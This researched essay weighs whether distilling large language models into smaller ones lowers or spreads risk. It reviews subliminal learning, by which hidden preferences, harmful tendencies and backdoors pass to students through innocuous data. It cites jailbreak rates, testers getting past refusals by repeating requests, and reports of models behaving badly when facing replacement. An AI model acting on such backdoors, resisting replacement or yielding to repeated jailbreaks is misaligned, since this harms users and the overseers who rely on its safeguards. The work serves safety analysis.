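At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as a prediction of what comes next. In the classic form of distillation, the developer runs the teacher and the student on the same text and adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities resemble the teacher's. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, set out several versions of the loss, which is the number that training tries to make as small as possible. The most common version is

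L = (1/N) × Σₙ Σᵥ p_T(v|n) × log[ p_T(v|n) / p_S(v|n) ]

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of positions in the training text, and n is one of them.
- v is a token, and the inner sum covers every token in the vocabulary.
- p_T(v|n) is the probability the teacher gives to v as the token at position n, given the text before it.
- p_S(v|n) is the probability the student gives to the same token.

If the two models agree exactly, every ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the loss is 0.

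Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and 2% to everything else, while the student gives 50%, 45% and 5%. Treating "everything else" as one token, the loss at this position is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.08 × log(0.08/0.45) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.05), which is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Training moves the student's figure for Canberra up toward 90% and its figure for Sydney down toward 8%, so the student learns both the right answer and which wrong answer is most likely.

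This method needs the teacher's probabilities, and the two models must share most of their vocabulary. Many developers use a simpler method that needs neither. They have the teacher write many answers and fine-tune the student on that text, as if people had written it. A teacher that completed the sentence about Australia 100 times would write "Canberra" about 90 times and "Sydney" about eight, so the text contains much the same information as the probabilities, but the student needs more text to learn it.

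### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. It also released six smaller models, which it had distilled from R1 by training them on text that R1 generated. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the smaller models have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion.

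DeepSeek collected 804,745 examples averaging about 5,400 tokens. Nearly half were mathematics and about a quarter were programming. For the reasoning examples, it had the teacher model answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers. Creating the data took about 5,000 hours of chip time, worth roughly $10,000 at rental prices.

DeepSeek made the students by fine-tuning open-weight models from two other families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on the examples for two or three passes, rather than training from scratch. Estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, the fine-tuning took about 10^20 FLOP for the smallest student, or three to four days on a single A100 at full speed. For the largest, it took less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

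| Model | Parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
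| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters but scored only three points lower on MATH-500 and seven lower on the competition problems. It scored more than nine points lower on the science questions, which depend more on knowing facts. This fits Li's finding that small models can learn to reason but have less room for obscure facts. The 1.5-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o in mathematics, 83.9% to 74.6%, but did much worse in science and programming.

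DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces the correct answers. After more than 10,000 training steps, this model solved 47% of the competition problems, compared with the distilled model's 72.6%. Most of what the distilled model gained was evidently much easier to copy from the teacher's written answers than to discover through reinforcement learning.

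These scores are now historical, but the recipe is still in use. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes distillation as a common tool for compressing and adapting language models, with recent work using teachers' written reasoning to train smaller ones. Tang and colleagues also report growing use of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. A student that has only read a teacher's work has never seen how to recover from its own typical mistakes, and on-policy training shows it. Developers often swap the two models' places in the formula:

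L = (1/N) × Σₙ Σᵥ p_S(v|n) × log[ p_S(v|n) / p_T(v|n) ]

This version of the loss penalizes the student most for giving a high probability to something to which the teacher gives a low probability. In the Australian example, the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.53 because the student gave Sydney a probability of 45%.

### What R1's students refuse

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned its other abilities. DeepSeek gave R1 much of this training in a late stage, using 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It reports that it generated the students' reasoning examples with a version of R1 from before that stage. Its table of the examples also has no separate category for safety. The students therefore had little opportunity to learn R1's refusals, though the 178,000 general examples may have included some.

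In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecommunications company China Unicom compared each student with a version of its original model that developers had trained to follow instructions. On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions about which content is risky, four of the six students did worse than the instruction-trained versions. The 14-billion-parameter student had the largest drop, scoring 81.9% compared with 91.6% for the instruction-trained version, while the 1.5-billion and 8-billion students did better than theirs. All six students were worse at recognising discrimination.

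Refusals changed less. The models declined between 52% and 64% of risky questions before distillation and between 55% and 63% after it. The share of harmful answers fell in four of the six, but the two largest Qwen students, which had given none before, now gave 1.3% and 0.9%. In the same company's *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), R1 itself refused 67.6% and gave no harmful answers, so the students were a little less safe than their teacher.

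The comparison is imperfect because, according to DeepSeek, five of the students started from base models without the instruction training that the comparison models had received. Those five may never have had good safety behavior to lose. The benchmark also partly reflects Chinese content rules, so its scores are weak evidence of whether a model would help with a weapon.

The 32-billion-parameter student did worse on XSTest, a set of English questions designed to check that models refuse the right things. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports that it fully refused only 26.5% of the unsafe prompts. After further safety training, the figure rose to 81.0%, with general ability intact. Zhang and colleagues did similar training with about 50,000 examples, and refusals rose by about 18 points across the R1 models, with no notable loss in reasoning.

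Refusals can weaken in distillation, but a developer who checks for this can restore them fairly easily. Refusals are still a "don't" control, and anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

A student doesn't inherit protections that sit outside the larger model. DeepSeek runs R1 behind a risk-control system that screens conversations. In DeepSeek's own tests with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the system and 4.3% with it. A company that downloads a student gets the weights but not the screening, and DeepSeek advises such users to set up a comparable system.

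### Preferences hidden in numbers

A student can also learn something from its teacher that doesn't appear in the training text. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning; *Nature* published the work in 2026. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

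1. They told a model, in its standing instructions, that it loved a certain animal. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and collected 30,000 answers.
3. They threw out every answer that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers and kept 10,000.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. This was the student.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal, and compared it with a student that had learned from an ordinary model's numbers.

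Students based on a Qwen model named several of the target animals much more often, though they named dogs, tigers and elephants less often. The effect was larger with politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher with a strong preference for Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the ordinary student. Training on numbers from the teachers that favored politicians also made the Qwen students less likely to refuse to discuss politicians.

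Inspecting the data would not have helped much. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from an ordinary model's, it did barely better than guessing. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports similar transfer through more realistic material, including worked solutions to mathematics problems and ordinary instructions and answers, even after every mention of the preference was removed. The effect grew with the amount of data.

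The original study also found that a teacher could pass on a tendency towards harmful behaviour, as well as harmless traits such as a love of owls. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other work shows that backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger, can also be passed on.

The usual explanation is that the teacher and student start with the same weights. Giving the teacher a preference for owls changes some of its weights, which slightly alters the numbers it generates. Training the student to generate the same numbers shifts the same weights in the same direction, so the student also acquires the preference for owls. The same training would have a different effect on a student with different starting weights.

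Researchers disagree about how general this is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when that set was of medium size, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the standing instructions. One student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the test used the same instructions as the training, but in only 13% without any instructions, close to its 9% before training.

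Tang and colleagues found the opposite about full fine-tuning, which did transfer preferences in their experiments. They also tested pairs of models that had different starting weights, training data, sizes or designs. Preferences still passed between them, but weakly:

| Teacher and student | Students that preferred the target more than every control student did | Median gain among those students |
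|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 percentage points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 percentage points |

Chance would rarely produce more than a third of the successes in the last row, so the weak effect seems real. But these models are tiny by commercial standards. In the van der Weijden experiments, one model family, Ministral, showed almost no transfer even between copies of the same model.

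A designer who wants a smaller model has less to worry about. The strong effect needs a teacher and student with the same starting weights, which normally means the same size, so it is mainly a risk for companies that fine-tune a model on the output of its own copy. R1's students started from other companies' models. The weak effect is harder to dismiss with on-policy training, where Tang and colleagues found that transfer was more consistent and needed less training. Some of the preference remained even after they removed the names of ten animals from the loss.

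### Knowledge the teacher was trained to suppress

Fine-tuning easily undoes most unlearning, but distillation can make unlearning last. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove its ability to use Korean. They also trained a comparison model on English alone.

In one experiment, the researchers trained two student models to imitate the English-only model. One started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both imitated the English-only model almost perfectly, so they could hardly have been told apart by their answers. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the copy recovered the language quickly because its weights had retained it, while the other student learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did.

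They then used a more realistic teacher, made by applying standard unlearning methods to the bilingual model, and distilled it into a student with random weights. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They got similar results when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which contain little information about Korean after unlearning has made the teacher predict it badly.

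Starting from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues found a compromise, which is to damage the unlearned model's weights partially and then repair it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise

The noise is a set of random numbers, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. If α is 0, nothing changes. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch. A larger α makes the forgotten ability harder to bring back, but the repair takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the result was about as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining needs. The unlearning step needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering needs a decision about all of it.

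They also tried this on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The model became more resistant to relearning but lost nearly five points on a test of general knowledge, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think they distilled on too little text, about 0.015% of the amount in Gemma's original training. Nobody has shown that the method works at the size of a commercial model.

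R1's students are a poor example of how to remove knowledge because they started from the weights of Qwen and Llama. Even if DeepSeek had made R1 forget everything about dangerous viruses, the students would have kept whatever Qwen and Llama had learned about those viruses from their own training text.

### What goes by default and what takes intent

When a designer distils a large model into a small one, the small model by default loses most of the large one's obscure facts, along with any skills that are in neither the training examples nor its starting weights. This reduces the hazard without anyone having to identify the dangerous facts in advance. But a small model built from another company's model starts with that model's knowledge, so the designer can rely on this default loss only when training from random weights.

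A smaller model doesn't lose dangerous skills by default if they are close to its task. A student model that learns to find bugs in software also learns something useful to a person who wants to exploit them. The designer can leave bug-finding examples out of the training data, unless the product is supposed to find bugs.

If the teacher and the student's base model share some piece of knowledge, the designer has to remove it deliberately. This means making the teacher unlearn it or filtering it from the training text, and then training a student whose starting weights don't contain it. Hidden preferences also take some thought to avoid, but choosing a student from a different model family makes them much weaker, at no extra cost if a suitable model exists.

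The designer has to make an effort to keep safeguards when distilling a large model into a smaller one. Refusals may or may not survive distillation, and the screening around the larger model does not carry over. A careless designer could therefore end up with a smaller model that has less knowledge but refuses fewer requests.

The invoice firm can avoid most of this. Its student only has to choose among a dozen department names, so the firm could train a small classifier from random weights on its own invoices, using a large model to label them. That student couldn't describe a virus or write a phishing email, even if its teacher could. A firm that wants a student to write letters to customers would almost certainly have to start from a model already trained to write English, which would have learned a great deal else too.

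## Do smaller distilled models lower the total risk or spread it?

A chemical company that drains a tank has less of the chemical, but a developer that distils a large model still has that model. Generating training text for a smaller model doesn't use up the large model's weights, so the developer ends up with both.

Routing, which sends easy queries to a small model and hard ones to a large model, doesn't get rid of the large model either. An attacker can reach it by writing a request that looks like a hard query.

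A small model therefore lowers the total risk only to the extent that it replaces something more dangerous. If it is used alongside the large model, it adds another possible source of failure.

### Models that are convenient to store

Kletz complained that companies stored methyl isocyanate for convenience, though their processes didn't need the stock. AI developers may be keeping old models for the same reason. At 8 bits per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek's R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Companies that stored less methyl isocyanate also saved money on equipment, but deleting a model saves almost nothing, and retraining it might cost tens of millions of dollars.

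An idle model is safer than an idle chemical tank in that its weights do nothing until someone runs them, whereas the methyl isocyanate stored at Bhopal reacted on its own once water got in. The danger is that a thief copies the file, or that someone inside the company runs the model without the usual controls.

Some stored models are easier to give up than others. A developer may keep a teacher to make more students, but it needs the teacher only while making them. The invoice firm will want new labels when its suppliers change their layouts, and it could rent a large model for an afternoon to write them.

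Developers and outside testers also use versions of a model with the safeguards off to find out what it can do. A version without safety training is the worst one to have stolen, because it has all the model's abilities and won't refuse. Because it is fairly cheap to recreate by fine-tuning, a developer could make it when a test is due and delete it afterwards, much as DuPont made methyl isocyanate (MIC) and used it at once.

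Shelved models, which a company has trained but decided not to release, are a harder case. A company that shelved a model because it did badly in safety tests is storing a dangerous system that no customer uses. But if the company deletes the model, its researchers may not be able to find out what went wrong.

There are other reasons to keep old models. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It said that some users value particular models, that researchers may want to study old ones, and that the models themselves might have interests that matter. It also reported that some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, so promising to preserve them might make them safer. The promise rules out deletion, but the company can meet it by storing an encrypted copy on a disk with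 no network connection, which is much safer than leaving the model on the servers that customers use.

### A sum for a teacher and its students

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the teacher. Suppose the teacher has an accident in any one year with probability P, and the accident does harm H. Someone distils it into N students, each of which has an accident with probability p. A student's accident does harm f × H, where f is a fraction, so if f is 0.01 the student does a hundredth of the teacher's harm. The expected harm per year is:

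- teacher alone: P × H
- teacher kept, students added: P × H + N × p × f × H
- teacher retired, students only: N × p × f × H

If the teacher model is used exactly as before, the student models can only add to the total risk. If the teacher is retired, distillation lowers the expected harm only when N × p × f is less than P.

In an invented example, a teacher model has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost $1 billion, so its expected harm is $10 million a year. Each student model distilled from it has a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that would cost $10 million, so its expected harm is $10,000 a year.

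| Students | Expected yearly harm if the teacher stays as before | Expected yearly harm if the teacher is retired |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | none |
| 100 | $11 million | $1 million |
| 1,000 | $20 million | $10 million |
| 10,000 | $110 million | $100 million |

If each distilled model carries a thousandth of its teacher's risk, 1,000 of them together carry as much risk as the teacher, and 10,000 carry ten times as much.

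Most real cases fall between the two columns. If using the students removes a share r of the teacher's risk, distilling lowers the total risk when N × p × f is less than r × P. If the company takes the teacher out of service and locks away its weights, r might be 0.9, which would put the break-even point in the example at 900 students.

Routing probably removes much less. If the students handle 80% of the queries, these will be the easy ones, such as reformatting a table, where a large model is unlikely to do serious harm. If the easy queries carried only a tenth of the teacher's risk, r would be 0.1 and the break-even point would be 100 students. Routing also doesn't reduce the risk of someone stealing the teacher's weights, which doesn't depend on how many queries the teacher answers.

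N should count roughly how many separate people or organisations can use the student in ways that could go wrong. Running the same student on ten servers to handle more customers doesn't in itself make the risk ten times greater, though the added customers may. A developer who publishes the weights no longer controls N, and also loses control of p because some people will download the model in order to misuse it.

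### Copies that fail together

Adding up the student models' risks gives the average harm, which is the same whether they fail separately or all at once, but the worst case is much worse if they fail together.

If the 1,000 students in the example fail independently, there will be about one accident a year on average, costing $10 million, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in a million. But if they all have the same fault, they will all fail together in one year out of 1,000. That year's accidents will cost $10 billion, ten times the cost of the teacher's worst accident, although each student is weak.

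Separate chemical tanks can share a cause of failure, such as a flood, but copies of a model have far more causes of failure in common. If 1,000 firms install the same distilled model to sort their email, and one hidden instruction makes it forward a firm's mail to a stranger, the instruction will probably work at all 1,000. Distilled models for different tasks would share fewer faults, but they often start from the same few open-weight models, as R1's did from Qwen and Llama, and could inherit a weakness from them.

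A fault shared by all copies of a model is easier to repair when the copies run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can correct the model once. With an open-weight model, each holder has to install the correction, and people who want the fault will keep it.

### When a student crosses a threshold

The example also assumes that a weaker student always does much less harm. If a dangerous ability appears only above some level of skill, f may be close to 0 just below that level and close to 1 just above it.

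Suppose further training takes the students past the threshold, raising f from 0.01 to 1. The expected harm from the 1,000 students is then $1 billion a year, and the break-even point falls from 1,000 students to 10. The models are still the same size, and their owners may not have noticed any change.

Uncertainty about where the threshold lies has nearly as large an effect. If a developer is 95% sure that its student is below the threshold, the average value of f is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.06. This is six times the original figure, and it lowers the break-even point to about 170 students. Most of the expected harm comes from the 5% chance that the developer is wrong. For a general-purpose student, money spent on testing whether it is really below the threshold may reduce expected harm more than money spent on making it slightly smaller.

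The invoice firm's classifier doesn't have this problem. It outputs only the name of a department, so f is practically 0 for anything worse than a lost invoice, and a million copies would still be harmless. Spreading small models increases the risk only if the models can do something dangerous.

### How long strong abilities stay closed

Two measures of how fast abilities spread are the time open-weight models take to match the best closed models and the time until a model with that ability fits on hardware an ordinary person can buy.

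The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had reached 153.5 five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

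The four-month estimate may be too short. According to Epoch AI, the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

The most direct evidence on hacking skills is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, each needing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5,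 which was nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders, so a model that succeeds there could still fail against a well-defended company.

Epoch also estimated, in an August 2025 analysis reproduced on the reference website Longterm Wiki, that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a card could run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. Epoch warned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the delay in practical use may be somewhat longer.

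The table includes some earlier and later readings, the later ones from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its findings by date.

| What trails the best closed models | Source | Date of estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability | Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Open-weight models, general ability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | about 4 months |
| Open-weight models released January to September 2025, hacking skills | AISI | 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
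| Open-weight models, hacking skills | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking skills | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Models that fit on one consumer graphics card, general ability | Epoch AI | August 2025 | up to a year |

The estimates differ on whether open-weight models are catching up. AISI found that the delay had shortened for hacking, while Epoch's later figure is at the long end of AISI's range. All the estimated delays are well under a year, except the longest one for models that run on a consumer graphics card. If the August 2025 estimate still holds, a good gaming computer can now run a model roughly equal to one that only a few companies could run last autumn.

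However, open-weight models aren't always small. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Quartz, 2026), and nobody can run it at home. The open-weight delay measures how quickly outsiders get the weights of a strong model. The consumer-hardware delay is better evidence about small models because it shows how quickly the same ability fits into fewer parameters.

### Do the open models refuse?

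The open-weight models' safeguards did little to hinder AISI's testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but usually complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. The UK and US government institutes later tested Kimi K3 together, and according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

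Both are large models. There is less evidence on small ones, though R1's distilled models refused risky questions about as often as the models they came from. Refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. AISI warns that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

A model doesn't need to refuse requests it can't carry out. Suppose a strong model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and gives useful help the other 1%. Someone who asks 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting that help. A weak model that always agrees but can't do the task gives no help, no matter how many times someone asks. A small model's poor score on a refusal test is therefore worrying only if the model could have carried out the request.

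### Copying a model without permission

A company can also lose control of a model's abilities without releasing the weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and that it objected to rivals secretly distilling Claude.

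OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on 30 September. The campaign began in early July and aimed to extract the reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they answer, which users normally can't see. Earlier in September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), had named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

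This makes it harder to keep a teacher model contained. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights from thieves, but that a model can be copied through its answers without the weights. Letting customers query a teacher therefore exposes it to copying in a way that keeping it in storage does not.

People disagree about how much ability a model gains by training on another model's answers. China's Ministry of Commerce denies that Chinese companies have distilled American models and says distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Moonshot has also denied distilling American models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* says the newest allegations, about OpenAI's flagship model, rely largely on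 anonymous sources, with no published server logs or training data. The accusers are mostly competitors of the accused. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, takes the distillation campaigns seriously but says it isn't clear how much capability they transfer.

OpenAI has run an experiment on this question. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes how researchers trained two copies of one student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive security:

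1. One copy saw what a user would see, including summaries of the teacher's reasoning.
2. The other saw the teacher's exact reasoning.
3. The researchers tested the hacking ability of both, then trained them further and tested them again.

OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that, after the initial training, the student that had seen the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only when the researchers let it use the most computation they tested, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning may limit how much hacking ability a copy gains. The result is mixed, though, and a copier would still have all the ordinary answers.

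OpenAI also worries that a student model can learn hacking skills from harmless programming examples, even if the teacher model refuses every request for an attack.

The companies' countermeasures seem to work, at least for the company that adopts them. OpenAI's internal tests recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards 54% of the time, and from GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2% of the time. Anthropic says it has cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. But IBTimes UK repeats a report that Anthropic's restrictions pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI. If this is true, the restrictions transferred risk to another company, as can happen when a chemical plant makes its own site safer in a way that increases the risk at a neighbouring one.

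Kimi K3, the model at the centre of the accusations, is also far too big to be a smallest-sufficient system. Copying by distillation can spread dangerous abilities without making any model smaller. Neither a ban on small models nor a company's choice to use them for its own work would prevent that.

The US government has tried to distinguish acceptable distillation from copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, praising distillation that makes "smaller, more efficient models" while he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. This distinction depends on permission and reveals little about safety, because a student model made with permission from the teacher's owner can have the same abilities as one made without it.

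### What a weaker model can't do

The same tests of Kimi K3 also give the best evidence that a weaker model can cap the harm. The institutes measured how far each model got towards exploiting 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The leading American models, tested with their outer safeguards switched off, gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never did, so f was 0 for that harm in these tests.

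The results from the simulated company network are less reassuring. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. That is only a rough estimate of its success rate, but if it is right, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The average can therefore mislead, because a model that usually fails is still dangerous if attackers can easily retry.

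Failed attacks are getting cheaper. AISI estimates that one long run on the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude, though extra runs don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step each time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of test performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 every year.

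The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at general tests because Moonshot may have trained it on Claude's answers, which would have contained little about attacks since Anthropic blocks such requests. This is the outlet's guess, and a simpler explanation is that the hardest exploits need more skill than Kimi K3 has. If the guess is right, it is encouraging, because a teacher's safeguards would limit what an unauthorised student learns. OpenAI's worry about harmless programming examples suggests that those safeguards might not be enough.

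### Where a small model removes a risk

Small models have some advantages that don't depend on how dangerous the strongest abilities are, the clearest being privacy. A clinic that uses a large model on a provider's servers has to send patients' notes to the provider, which may keep copies for a while. If the clinic runs a small model on its own computer, the notes stay on site.

Running a small model on the clinic's own computers is better than dividing a chemical stock among many sites, because the clinic has to keep its patients' records anyway. Sending the records to the provider creates an extra store, and the small model removes that store without creating a new one. The gain is smaller if the clinic's computers are badly protected, since a new program that reads every record gives an intruder another way to reach them.

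A small model is also easier to test. The invoice classifier has only a dozen possible answers, so the firm can measure how often each is wrong, whereas a tester can't check every request that people might make of a general assistant. Even when a small model has a broader task, each run costs less, so the same budget covers more tests. Low running costs help attackers too, but a firm that tests its model before installing it can run its tests first.

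Using the strongest systems less also reduces risk, although by an uncertain amount. Fewer staff need access to them, they process fewer documents from strangers, and the company can check the remaining queries more closely. This benefit disappears if the company spends the savings on running them for new jobs.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

The argument about whether cheap models spread risk is older than these measurements. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from a simple relationship:

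performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

The function fₕ converts money into computation, and it improves as chips get cheaper. The function fₐ converts computation into performance, and it improves as training methods get better. An improvement in either has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, so the richest developers can build a stronger system than anyone had before.

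Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Epoch AI has since estimated that better methods cut the training compute needed for the same general capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes $70 million of computing to train today would take about $12 million next year, $2 million the year after and $300,000 in the third year, even if chips got no cheaper.

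Pilz and colleagues describe how a dangerous ability would spread as AI becomes more efficient. A large developer reaches it first, later a medium-sized company can reproduce it, and eventually an individual can too. By then the large developer has moved on to abilities that nobody else has. Efficiency therefore both spreads old hazards and creates new ones.

For a designer, one firm's choice of a small model is separate from the trend that made the choice possible. The trend lets the invoice firm do with a small model what once needed a large one, and it lets everyone else do the same with more dangerous tasks. The firm's choice barely affects this, but a developer who publishes a capable general-purpose student model does affect it, because other people are saved the cost of training one. How much the published model adds depends on what people could already download. The first open-weight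 model of a given strength may add a lot, while the thousandth adds very little.

Pilz and colleagues recognise several limits to their picture:

- Some dangerous abilities may not need much compute. They mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. Such an ability could appear first in the hands of a small group, without any large developer to discover it and warn people.
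- The leaders' advantage shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. Once a classifier reads handwriting almost perfectly, a better one is worth little. If a harmful task has a similar ceiling, small developers catch up with the leaders, and the leaders can no longer defend against them by being ahead.
- Developers can release their weights or lose them to thieves, which lets others skip the cost of training. Distillation through a model's answers is a further shortcut, and it weakens the assumption that a developer who sells access keeps control.

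They put most hope in the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its arrival in many hands. The leading developers could use that time to warn governments, and to find and repair weaknesses with their stronger models before weaker models can exploit them. AISI also describes the open-weight delay as time for defenders to prepare, and its figures put the delay at 4 to 7 months.

Whether that is enough depends on the kind of harm. Pilz and colleagues think defence may work for software but doubt it will for biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for what a somewhat weaker one helped to make. For software, the time may also be shorter than it looks. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

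Openness also helps defenders. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can.
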